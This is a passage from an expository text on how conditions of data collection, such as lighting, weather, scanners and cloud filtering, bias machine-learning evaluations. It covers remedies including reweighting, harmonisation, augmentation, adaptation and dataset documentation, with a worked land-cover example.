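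The test works on text too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer is supposed to depend on both sentences. A model trained on both was right 89.4% of the time, but one that received only the second was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that reads both sentences might reach some of the same answers by comparing them properly, so the paper goes too far in arguing that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects shortcuts.

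Content removal, like a linear probe, shows that information is available but not that a particular model relies on it. It can also miss shortcuts inside the removed region, such as a drain in the lung. The mask can carry information too, because blacking out the exact outline of each lung preserves its shape. A rectangle of the same size on every film is safer.

### One subject under two conditions

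The most direct evidence comes from recording the same subject twice and changing only the condition. A team might place a dummy at a crossing, photograph it at noon and at midnight, and count how often the detector's output changes. The paired smartphone and camera photographs described earlier worked this way, as did the tissue slides scanned on several machines.

Such pairs measure how the condition affects results for the same subject, which may differ from performance in use, where the subjects can change along with the condition. For example, the people on a street at midnight differ from those there at noon, and may be running for a bus or lying in the road. Repeating a medical scan just for a test may also expose a patient to unnecessary radiation.

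When nobody can record a subject again, reweighting the test data may help. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), which tests models of physiological recordings, gives each held-out record a weight:

weight = desired share of that label and source / their share in the test data

Reweighting the test records can preserve, remove or reverse the link between label and source found in the training data, without changing the records or the model. If removing or reversing the link lowers a classifier's score more than it lowers a control classifier's score, the difference shows how much the classifier's decisions depend on the link.

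Of the two imaginary hospitals with 1,000 films each, one found pneumonia on 40% of its films and the other on 2%. At those rates, a rule that uses only the hospital to predict pneumonia has an AUC of 0.79. The same rule has an AUC of 0.5 if the rates are equal and 0.21 if they are reversed. A model that used only the lungs would have the same AUC in all three cases, provided that pneumonia looked the same at both hospitals.

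But the reversed test has to count each of the second hospital's 20 pneumonia films 20 times, so a few unusual patients could change the result. If that hospital had supplied no pneumonia films, there would be nothing to reweight. The early COVID-19 collections had this fault.

### How much a few rare cases can prove

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a detector fails on every night picture in the test set. If 100 of the 10,000 images show night scenes, failing on all of them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Developers therefore need a separate score for each condition.

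Even a perfect separate score leaves a lot of doubt when there are few images. If a detector fails on a share p of night images, the chance that it gets through n independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent night images, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
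|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a model has no failures on 100 test images, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. One failure in the 100 raises that limit to 4.7%. If night scenes make up 1% of a random sample, finding 100 takes about 10,000 images, so collecting night scenes deliberately is usually cheaper.

Safety standards can require far lower failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos list a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses for the highest grade of safety component that operates only occasionally. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. They also cite a target of one failure per 100 million hours for road vehicles, which would take about 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate. A car can miss a pedestrian in one frame without failing as a whole, since the next frame follows in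 a fraction of a second and other sensors may help, but no ordinary image test comes close to proving such a rate.

The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample of night scenes, but a hundred frames from one drive are not. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that many datasets are quota samples, in which the creators decide how many pictures of each kind they want and then collect whatever is convenient. Quota samples are reliable only under strict assumptions, including that selection within each quota is close to random. A hundred night pictures from one brightly lit boulevard would fill the quota but provide little information about country roads.

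They conclude from this that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. That conclusion is too sweeping, because a test on randomly chosen nights from a particular city is good evidence about nights in that city. Following their recommendation also requires tests, and two practical ones are removing content and changing one condition at a time.

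### Generated test pictures

If night pictures are scarce, software can turn day pictures into night ones. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling gaps in test sets this way, for evaluators who cannot examine a model's training data. First, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, such as "during the night", finds conditions with few examples. An image generator then changes the lighting of existing pictures but keeps the scene, so the original labels still apply. Finally, a statistical check compares the embeddings of the generated pictures with those of real ones.

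They tried the method on wildlife pictures from camera traps, where the task was to tell whether an animal was present, and on driving pictures from BDD100K. On each dataset, they compared a model trained on day pictures with one trained on both day and night pictures. The wildlife scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the driving scores are mAP50, both out of 1.

| Model | Real day | Generated night | Real night |
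|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, trained on day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Wildlife, trained on both | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |
| Driving, trained on day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Driving, trained on both | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

The generated night pictures gave nearly the same scores as real ones. On the original test sets, which had few night pictures, models trained only on day pictures scored slightly higher than models trained on both day and night pictures, so choosing by score would have picked the worse models. After Hashemi and colleagues added generated night pictures to the test sets, the models trained on both scored higher, as they did with real night pictures.

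But the generator was trained on real night pictures from the same dataset, so the method cannot simulate a condition that nobody has photographed. It saves labelling, because the boxes and animal labels carry over from the day pictures. Anyone with enough real night pictures to train the generator could also label a hundred of them and test the model directly.

A badly matched generator can produce misleading test scores. When Hashemi and colleagues used the driving generator on the wildlife pictures, the day-only model scored 0.282, almost four times its real night score. It appeared to trail the other model by only 0.06, when the real gap was 0.37. Many of the wildlife cameras switch to black-and-white infrared at night, but the driving generator produced dark colour pictures. The statistical check flagged this mismatch. However, it also flagged the use of the wildlife generator on the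 driving pictures, where the scores stayed close to the real ones. The check is therefore only a rough guide to whether a generated test will be accurate.

Stammel and colleagues used generated images to imitate a change of scanner. On chest X-rays, tests with the generated X-rays correctly predicted in every case whether scores would rise or fall on the other scanner make, and the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93. Simple alterations such as sharpening reached 0.30 at best. The high correlation is partly due to the design. Scores fell on one make and rose on the other, so a test that got only the two directions right would already do well. A measure based only on the ranking of the changes was much lower, at 0.49.

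For mammograms, tests on generated images showed the correct direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated the fall, especially on one older scanner. This generator had also been trained on images from the scanners it imitated, though without the diagnostic labels.

Generated pictures are best for finding weaknesses and comparing models. If a detector misses a pedestrian who is still plainly visible after the lighting changes, developers have a good reason to investigate. Passing is weaker evidence, because the generator may have left out whatever causes failures. Hashemi and colleagues found that their generated rain and snow mostly darkened the sky, without adding the wet roads and umbrellas of real bad weather. A thousand generated night scenes without a failure also can't establish that the real failure rate is below 0.3%, because they are a sample of the generator's output,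 not of real driving conditions.

### Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs do the job instead?

Some systems include a detector that raises an alarm when a new input differs too much from the training data. Such a detector can catch a simple gap in coverage even if the developer doesn't know how the data were collected. A detector fitted to thermometer readings taken between 08:00 and 20:00 would reject a request for the temperature at 02:00, and one fitted to daytime images from a car camera might well flag images taken at night.

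An alarm for unfamiliar inputs cannot catch errors on inputs that look familiar. The ship's crew that skipped most of the 5 m waves still logged plenty of strong wind, so strong wind would not set off the alarm, even though the model would underestimate the waves by 0.6 m. A hospital's metal token is also familiar, and a pneumonia network that relies on it is most at risk of error when the token looks exactly as it did in training. Conversely, a harmless change, such as a new border around the picture, might set off the alarm constantly.

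Related tools try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for instance from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets where the label has a strong but misleading link to some other attribute, which is where models are most likely to learn shortcuts. When the researchers formed groups without such links, the methods ranked performance fairly well.

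An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is still worth having in a car or a clinic, where someone can respond by slowing down or asking a doctor. But its developers have to choose how different an input must be to set it off. They need examples of the conditions they are worried about to check that setting, so they have to know which conditions the training data left out.

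## What can be corrected after collection and what needs new data

Once developers know which conditions their training data left out, they can sometimes correct a model without collecting more data. The table lists five remedies, starting with the least demanding, and shows which effects of the collection conditions each can repair.

| Remedy | What it requires | Missing or rare conditions | Selection on the outcome | Instrument differences | Shortcuts |
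|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A record of each example's conditions | Rare ones only | Only if recorded variables explain the selection | Only for instruments in the data | Yes, if every class appears under every condition |
| Harmonisation | Data from every instrument | No | No | Yes | Partly, with the same restriction |
| Augmentation and simulation | Knowledge of how a condition changes the data | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, if it varies the misleading clue |
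| Adaptation | Unlabelled data from the target conditions | Mostly | No | Partly | Not reliably |
| New data | Time, money and access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies only if people collect the new data differently from the old.

### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. The weight of an example is

w = share of its condition in use / share of its condition in the training data

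During training, the algorithm multiplies the loss on each example by its weight. The average loss then reflects the mix of conditions in use.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 street images show night scenes, but 30% of the images in use will come from night driving. Each night image gets a weight of 0.30/0.01, or 30, and each daytime image a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The mix is now right, but it depends heavily on 100 pictures. The effective sample size measures this cost:

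effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 95,000, so the effective sample size is about 1,050. If losses vary about as much by day as at night, the reweighted set estimates the average loss about as precisely as 1,050 images in the right proportions would. Adding another 10,000 images with the same 1% share of night scenes would raise the effective sample size to about 2,100, while adding just 100 images, all of night scenes, would raise it to about 2,000.

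If the training data contain no night images, the weight is 0.30/0, which is undefined. Reweighting therefore cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the training data.

Weighting can also remove the association between a label and a condition of collection. In the example of two hospitals with 1,000 chest X-rays each, hospital A found pneumonia on 400 films and hospital B on 20. A weight of 10.5 for each of B's pneumonia films and 0.525 for each of A's, with matching weights for the other films, would make pneumonia equally common at both, so the hospital would no longer predict the disease. But the 420 pneumonia films would have an effective sample size of only 76, and half their total weight would come from hospital B's 20 patients.

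Weighting the images may have less effect on a large neural network than on a simple model. If the network already fits the 100 night images almost perfectly, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 30 changes little. The network may have memorised those images without learning to handle other night scenes.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation removes differences between instruments or sites from the data. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published a widely used method, ComBat, in 2007 for measurements of gene activity, and researchers later applied it to brain scans. Suppose several scanners have measured the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at many points. ComBat works as follows:

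1. For each point, fit a regression that predicts thickness from the scanner and from characteristics worth keeping, such as age and diagnosis.
2. Subtract the overall average and the part due to age and diagnosis, then divide by the typical spread of what is left.
3. Calculate the mean and spread of the remaining values for each scanner.
4. Move these estimates part of the way towards the same scanner's typical values over all points, so that a scanner with few patients does not get an extreme correction at one point.
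5. Subtract the scanner's mean, divide by its spread, return to the original scale, and add back the average and the part due to age and diagnosis.

Whether this works depends on how patients and healthy people were divided between the scanners. Say the cortex is 2.5 mm thick in healthy people and 2.3 mm in patients, and scanner B reads 0.1 mm too high. If half the people on each scanner are patients, the averages are 2.4 mm on A and 2.5 mm on B. Subtracting the 0.1 mm difference from B's measurements leaves the 0.2 mm effect of the disease.

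If all the healthy people went through A and all the patients through B, the averages are 2.5 mm and 2.4 mm. Aligning them removes the effect of the disease along with the scanner error. Including the diagnosis in the regression does not help, because the data provide only one equation:

scanner effect + disease effect = −0.1 mm

The true values, 0.1 and −0.2, satisfy it, but so do 0 and −0.1. No calculation on these scans can separate the two effects.

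Many real collections fall between these extremes. Suppose scanners A and B measure equal numbers of people, and 20% of those on A and 80% of those on B are patients. The raw difference between patients and healthy people is then 0.14 mm, while the true difference is 0.2 mm. Aligning the scanner averages without regard to diagnosis makes the estimate slightly worse, at 0.13 mm. A regression on both scanner and diagnosis recovers the true difference, because both scanners measured both groups. Developers need to estimate such a correction from the training data alone, since using diagnoses from the test data would leak the answers.

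Scanning a few people on both machines would measure the scanner effect directly, even if every patient in the original data had been scanned on machine B. This requires new scans, but far fewer than collecting the whole dataset again.

### Augmentation and simulated darkness

Augmentation means randomly altering training images so that a model trains on more varied images. *2PCNet* (Kennerley, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a method for adapting detectors from day to night, includes a set of alterations called NightAug. NightAug randomly changes the brightness and contrast of daytime images and adds blur, noise and glare. It leaves random patches unaltered at each step, because street lighting is uneven.

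NightAug raised a detector's average precision at night from 45.2 to 45.8. The detector was already training on unlabelled night images, so the gain might have been larger without them.

Making a picture darker is easy, but making it look like a photograph taken in the dark is harder. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a test of how well models answer questions about dark rooms, first convert each stored pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to an approximate amount of light. They then reduce the light by a chosen number of stops and convert it back:

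new value = (x^2.2 × 2^(−stops))^(1/2.2)

A real camera also adds noise, which matters more when there is little light. Park and colleagues simulated four kinds of sensor noise and compared the results with real pairs of bright and dark photographs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between simulated and real noise, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, was 14.8 with darkening alone and 3.3 with the simulated noise added. The photographs all came from one model of indoor camera, so the noise settings may not suit a car camera.

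*Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* criticizes the usual practice of augmenting data without first finding out what is missing, and warns of side effects. For example, rotating a picture also rotates the direction of the light. This matters for a robot that uses shadows to judge depth, but probably not for a program that sorts photographs of cups.

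### Adapting to night images without labels

Poor light makes night images hard to label, so adaptation uses a model to label them. The usual procedure has two copies of a detector, called the student and the teacher.

The student first trains on labelled daytime images, and developers copy its weights (here, its parameters) to the teacher. The teacher then draws boxes on unlabelled night images. The program keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold, often 80%, as pseudo-labels. The student trains on these together with the real daytime labels, usually on an altered version of the night image that makes the task harder. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. Kennerley and colleagues used

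new teacher weights = 0.9996 × old teacher weights + 0.0004 × student weights

This averages over roughly the last 2,500 versions of the student, which makes the pseudo-labels more stable.

The method's weakness is that the teacher is first trained only on daytime images. Its high-confidence boxes fall mainly on the parts of a night scene that look most like day, so the student gets little training on the dark parts. If the teacher labels a reflection as a car with high confidence, the student learns the error and the averaging passes it back to the teacher.

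Kennerley and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the teacher's confident boxes to the student's proposed regions and running both networks on the combined list. The student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities for every region, with less weight on the uncertain ones. This change raised the score of the basic student–teacher method from 31.7 to 45.2, compared with 41.1 for a detector trained only on daytime images.

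Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, used a much larger model for labelling. They started with the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, which had been trained on a very large collection of images. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only the part that draws boxes, using labelled images from the Cityscapes driving dataset. This model labelled the target images once. They then trained a smaller detector on those labels and also trained it to produce features similar to DINOv2's.

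The table gives average precision at night. The two columns come from different datasets and are not comparable with each other.

| Training data | Kennerley and colleagues, BDD100K | Lavoie and colleagues, ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images (daytime) | 41.1 | 19.7 |
| Labelled night images | 46.2 | 24.6 |
| Labelled source and unlabelled night images | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| Labelled source and labelled night images | not reported | 37.2 |

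Adapted detectors matched or beat those trained only on labelled night images. But they also had labelled daytime images, which help at night too, so this result doesn't show that pseudo-labels are as good as real ones. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, between Lavoie and colleagues' adapted detector and one trained with real labels for both day and night images. The adapted detector came within 0.8 points of the other, but with only 106 test images that difference is too small to interpret.

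The night set also had only 400 training images. The daytime set from BDD100K, which differs from Cityscapes in place and camera rather than lighting, had 36,728 labelled target images. With that many real labels, training on them still worked clearly better than adaptation. The detector trained on them scored 54.4, and the adapted one scored 47.8.

The 2023 result also depends on the measure. On a stricter score that rewards tighter boxes, the night-trained detector scored slightly higher than Kennerley and colleagues' adapted one (23.9 against 23.5). Even on the original score, the night-trained detector was better at finding riders (35.0 against 30.8) and traffic lights (52.2 against 49.4).

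Adaptation can also make a detector worse. In the same comparison, three earlier student–teacher methods scored between 34.6 and 38.5, below the 41.1 of the detector trained without night images. Adding a network that trains the detector to make its day and night features indistinguishable lowered the new method's score from 46.4 to 44.5. Kennerley and colleagues suspect that this suppressed useful information about night scenes, much as harmonisation can remove a real effect of disease. Developers still need a labelled night test set to notice either failure.

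### Collecting what is missing

Adaptation reduces the labelling needed for night driving, but it still requires footage filmed at night. For driving data, the simplest plan is to choose filming times at random from the hours and dates when the system will operate. Random dates over several years should include fog in roughly its natural proportion, provided that crews do not cancel because of the forecast.

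A dataset collected in natural proportions may contain too few examples of a rare condition. Deliberately collecting more of them, then weighting the data to match use, reduces precision only slightly. If night scenes make up half of 10,000 images but 30% of use, each night image gets a weight of 0.6 and each daytime image a weight of 1.4. The effective sample size is about 8,600, and developers have 5,000 night images for training and testing.

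To prevent shortcuts, a team should photograph every class under every condition, or at least in random order. The students who photographed the insects and the teams that assembled the early COVID-19 collections did neither.

When the outcome affects which cases are recorded, correcting the bias requires observations collected regardless of the outcome. The ship's crew that avoided measuring high waves underestimated the average wave height in strong wind by 0.6 m. An automatic gauge that took 100 independent readings at random moments in strong wind would typically be off by 0.1 m, so its readings would give a better estimate than any number of the crew's. In Jia and colleagues' chemistry experiment, random choice likewise produced a better training set for finding new reactions.

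If a camera cannot record the target, more filming will not help, and the system needs another sensor. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark, although fog and snow scatter the beam. Radar works better in bad weather but gives a coarser picture.

In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether lidar helps vision-language models answer questions about real night and rain scenes. They converted the lidar measurements into overhead images that the models could take as input. One general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 64.2% of the night questions correctly with the camera alone and 73.0% with lidar added. In rain, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 62.9%. A model trained for these questions on camera images alone gained nothing from lidar, scoring 71.6% without it and 71.4% with it. It may have learned to rely entirely on the camera. Similarly,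 Stricker and colleagues' satellite models had radar data all along, but did much better under cloud after training on cloudy scenes.

### The dispute over scale

Some researchers expect larger models and datasets to close many of these gaps without such targeted work. Developers increasingly start from a pretrained model, which has had general training on a large dataset before it learns a particular task. If that dataset is varied enough, it may already include the conditions that a smaller one lacks.

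Lavoie and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They trained a DINOv2 labeller and an ordinary small detector with box labels only from Cityscapes. On the night images, the labeller scored 39.4 and the small detector 19.7. Adding real night labels to the small detector's training raised its score to 37.2, still below the labeller's. On BDD100K's daytime images, labellers built on DINOv2 encoders with 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters scored 42.7, 45.7 and 51.1. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found that the classifiers that handled poor exposure best were all large and trained on a lot of data.

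However, DINOv2's pretraining collection is so large that it probably includes night pictures. DINOv2's success may therefore show that pretraining can supply the missing coverage, rather than that a model doesn't need it.

Researchers who study imaging geometry argue that a model cannot recover some kinds of variation missing from its training data. In the experiment with computer-generated LEGO bricks, accuracy fell most when the training data left out colours or resting positions. Leaving out a range of camera angles did not reduce accuracy in the main test, which used varied bricks. But in a repeat of that test with plain rectangular bricks, one network recognised 99% of bricks from familiar angles and 66% from the missing ones.

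The researchers suggest that the sloping and curved surfaces of the varied bricks supplied views similar to those from the missing camera angle. If so, their result partly supports the case for large, varied datasets, since variety in shape made up for a gap in viewpoint. Variety could not have made up for a side that no picture showed and no other brick resembled. The study did not test a model pretrained on web-scale data, so it does not show what such a model could do.

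It is not always easy to tell which dataset is more varied. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of pretraining data constant and changed only where it came from. They built seven sets of 700,000 satellite images each, one from each of six continents and one with equal numbers from all six. They pretrained the same kind of model on each set, then trained a simple classifier on each model's features to identify places such as solar farms and swimming pools around the world.

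| Pretraining images | Accuracy on the worldwide test |
|---|---|
| Europe | 33% |
| North America | 32% |
| South America | 27% |
| Asia | 27% |
| All six continents equally | 23% |
| Oceania | 23% |
| Africa | 15% |
| No pretraining | 12% |

The European set beat the worldwide one, and it was best or joint best on test images from every continent except North America. Further training on 700,000 labelled images narrowed the differences, but the best and worst sets still differed by more than 10 percentage points.

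Kaur and colleagues looked for a property to explain the ranking. For each image and colour band, they sorted the pixel values into 100 bins and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels in a bin. Bare desert has low entropy because most of its pixels are alike, while a mixture of fields, roofs and water has high entropy. Across ten pretraining sets, average entropy correlated with performance at 0.84, compared with 0.42 for the balance between continents.

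Ten sets are too few to establish that entropy causes the difference, and continents differ in many other ways. Comparing high-entropy and low-entropy images from the same continent would test this more directly. European pictures also may not be enough for a place with no labelled data, because the labelled examples in this experiment came from the same regions as the test images. The experiment does show that spreading a collection evenly over a map doesn't guarantee useful variety.

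Training on more web data seems most promising for conditions that many people photograph and share, such as city streets at night. It is less promising for images from a hospital's new scanner, or for satellite views at an hour when no satellite passes, because even a larger crawl of the web may contain few or no examples of either.

### Vision-language models in darkness and bad weather

Vision-language models are trained on very large and varied data, so they are a good test of how much scale helps. Park and colleagues tested several on roughly 9,400 questions about rooms, darkening the pictures to five levels that ranged from a quarter of the original light to 1/512.

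Accuracy fell in every model. At the darkest level, some did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the questions. One model missed 89% of the objects it was asked about but reported an absent object only 5% of the time. It also answered "black" to 88% of the questions about colour, though that was correct for only 15%. Software that brightens dark pictures improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but lowered it at the three milder ones.

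Some information is certainly lost at these levels. Ordinary image files store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. By the formula above, a pure white surface has a value of only 15 at the darkest level, so everything in the room is recorded in at most 16 shades per colour.

A comparison with people suggests that lost information is only part of the problem. On a separate set of open-ended questions, people's scores fell from 85.1 in good light to 50.7 with 1/181 of the light, while the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell only from 75.0 to 66.8. As in the SNAP test, the files probably contained details that only a model could use. However, some of GPT-4o's answers may have been good guesses about ordinary rooms, and this part of the study had no text-only score for comparison.

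Other recent tests also found large losses. In *SynDORBench* (2026), which varies lighting and distance, no model reached an F1 score of 0.8 at night, although many did so easily by day. Night-vision enhancement recovered part of the loss. Smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3 tended to beat larger ones overall, though mid-sized models showed some promise at night. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) tested how well models outline the object a question refers to, and found substantially worse results in bad weather on both simulated and real images.

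Yan and colleagues tested 14 existing models with real camera, lidar and radar data from driving in bad weather. Most were weakest at judging what each sensor could detect and much better at choosing a cautious action, such as slowing down. GPT-5 chose the correct action 92% of the time but correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe only 54% of the time. A model can score well on choosing actions by nearly always choosing caution.

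The next table shows how often models correctly judged whether an object was fully, partly or not at all visible to a sensor. The last two rows show ObsDrive, Yan and colleagues' own model, before and after training on bad-weather data.

| Model | Normal | Rain | Fog | Sleet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 39.1% | 37.8% | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 49.8% | 55.0% |
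| ObsDrive, normal weather only | 65.4% | 60.4% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| ObsDrive, after bad-weather training | 68.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 63.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that bad weather clearly impairs the models, but GPT-5 did better in sleet and snow than in normal weather. The task may explain this, because a model that often answers "not visible" will be right more often if sleet hides most objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores also call for some caution, because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the labels and questions before people checked them.

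When ObsDrive was trained only in normal weather, it did far worse in sleet and snow than in normal conditions. Training in bad weather raised its score by 28 points in sleet and 26 in snow, but by less than three in normal weather. The training method also changed, from copying worked answers to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A better method alone would probably have raised the scores more evenly, so much of the gain seems to come from the new weather data.

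The improvement carried over only weakly to another dataset. On driving pictures with simulated darkness, fog, rain and snow, ObsDrive beat its base model in every comparison, but by at most 2.4 points. Those pictures were taken in different places with different cameras, and the questions about them were also different.

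## Stating how data were collected and judging a system from it

People who did not gather a dataset need a written record of how it was collected, because they often can't tell from the files alone which conditions it leaves out. For example, a folder of clear satellite images doesn't show that someone discarded the cloudy ones.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record gives the date, hour and place of each example, the site, the instrument and its settings, and the operator. A reader can then compare the data with the target conditions one at a time. The hour matters as much as the date, because dates spread evenly over ten years would not show that a satellite always passed in mid-morning. Developers should copy the instrument settings into a separate table before they resize or upload anything, because only 3.3% of the web images that Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed still had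 their exposure settings.

The record also needs to state the rule for discarding examples precisely enough for someone else to apply it, such as "we removed images with 10% cloud or more" rather than "we removed poor images". A list of the discarded examples with their dates and places is better still, because it shows which conditions the rule removed most often.

A reader needs to know who or what assigned the labels, and on what evidence. A radiologist's report and a laboratory test can lead to different labels for the same patient. If annotators label images just by looking at them, any mistake they make consistently will be in both the training and test labels, so no one can detect it from the test score.

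Finally, the record should show how each condition varies with the label, because separate totals may not reveal a link between them. In Dietterich's insect project, the number of photographs per day and the number per species could both have been even, but a table of species against days would have shown that the students photographed each species on its own day.

### Datasheets and how completely people fill them in

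Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part that lists its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed doing the same for training data. Their datasheet is a standard questionnaire about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what it should be used for. One of the questions, listed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), is whether the dataset contains all possible examples or a sample from a larger set. The questionnaire does not explicitly require a table of collection conditions against labels, so anyone who fills it in should add one.

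*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and for model cards, the equivalent documents for trained models. These counts don't show how often people fill in the documents, which is much harder than citing them.

*CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 papers about datasets for 30 fields from Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing training data. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of them. Nearly all gave basic facts such as the dataset's name and creators, and more than 90% described its uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection, and fewer than a quarter described what data were missing. Most authors therefore acknowledge limits in their data but leave out the dates that would help readers find limits the authors missed. Robotics papers documented the fewest fields, 17.7 on average,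 although a robot's cameras are exposed to changes in lighting.

These figures cover only what the papers state. Some creators may have published the dates elsewhere, for example in the data files. A completed field can also be too vague to use, so the share of completed fields is only a rough measure of quality.

Documentation on the websites where developers download datasets has similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found descriptions of the examples for 92% of datasets and of past uses for 95%. Warnings about unsuitable uses were almost absent, appearing for only a couple of datasets on Hugging Face. The study suggests that people often fill in fields because the website's form prompts them to. If so, adding a field for the start and end dates of collection could help more than further appeals for transparency.

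A complete datasheet also can't help someone who does not know which dataset a model was trained on. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated component lists for models on Hugging Face and found that missing names of training datasets were among the major gaps.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no organisation should admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. This is sensible for new data. For older collections, the form should accept "unknown" if nobody remembers the answer, because leaving a date blank is better than guessing it.

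### A land-cover model, from record to judgement

Suppose a company has trained a model to sort satellite images of farmland into cropland and pasture. Its record contains the following:

- Instrument: one satellite with one camera, at fixed settings.
- Time: June to August of two years, always at about 10:30 in the morning.
- Place: 40 lowland districts in one country.
- Discard rule: the company removed every image with 10% cloud or more, which left 16,000 of 80,000.
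- Labels: annotators decided by looking at the images and did not visit the fields.
- Test: the company kept four districts out of training, and the model agreed with the annotators on 92% of the 1,600 images from them.

The table of months against labels shows that the classes are unevenly spread across months. The totals alone look well balanced, with 8,000 images of each class and 6,500 images each in June and August.

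| Month | Cropland | Pasture |
|---|---|---|
| June | 6,000 | 500 |
| July | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| August | 500 | 6,000 |

The cloud rule caused this. Farmers grow crops mainly in the east of the country, where skies were clearest in June, and keep animals mainly in the west, where skies were clearest in August. Someone who knew only the month an image was taken could answer "cropland" for June, "pasture" for August and either one for July, and be right for 13,500 of the 16,000 images, or 84%. A model could learn to estimate the month from the length of the shadows or the dryness of the ground.

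The test districts have the same mix of months and classes, so they include only 50 images of pasture in June and 50 of cropland in August. A model could get all 100 of these wrong and still score up to 94%, so the score of 92% does not show that the model can tell cropland from pasture in months when that class was rarely photographed.

The next table lists some claims that a salesperson might make about the model.

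| Claim | Standing on this record | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with the annotators on about 92% of clear summer images from similar districts, in the same mix of months and classes | Supported | Score a random sample of such images from the next summer |
| The model does not tell the classes apart by the hour of the pass | Supported | Check that the time stamps are the same for both classes |
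| The model distinguishes crops from pasture, not June from August | Untested | Score June pasture and August cropland separately |
| The labels match what grew in the fields | Untested | Visit 200 randomly chosen fields |
| The model works in winter | Untested | Label and score winter images of the same districts |
| The model works through partial cloud | Untested | Score cloudy images taken within a few days of clear ones |
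| The model works with another satellite | Untested | Compare images of the same fields from both satellites on the same day |
| The company has tested the model for use all year round | Contradicted | Check the dates of the test images |
| The training images are typical of what the satellite records | Contradicted | Compare the kept images with the discarded ones |

Both contradicted claims are about the data or the testing. A record can seldom contradict a claim about performance. Because there are no winter images, nobody has shown that the model works in winter, but it might, since bare ploughed soil is easy to tell from grass. Assuming that an untested model does not work is also a mistake, the opposite of the salesperson's.

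The data support narrow but useful claims. All the images come from the same hour, so the model cannot have used the time of day as a shortcut. This is one advantage of collecting data under narrow conditions, although the dataset has no afternoon images as a result.

A ministry that maps farmland once a year can wait for a clear summer day. It needs to test the model on June pasture and August cropland, preferably with more than 50 images of each, and to visit some fields. With 200 randomly chosen fields, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. An insurer that wants to use every summer pass has a larger problem, because 80% of the images would be too cloudy to have entered the training or test data. Even if the 92% accuracy held for clear images, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, so the insurer needs a test on cloudy images before it buys the model.

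### European and American rules on data

The EU AI Act legally requires part of this record for "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data to suit the system's purpose. They must consider how they collected the data and where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what biases it may contain, and what gaps need filling. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". As far as the purpose requires, it must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The Act's annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets.

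Developers do not have to comply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

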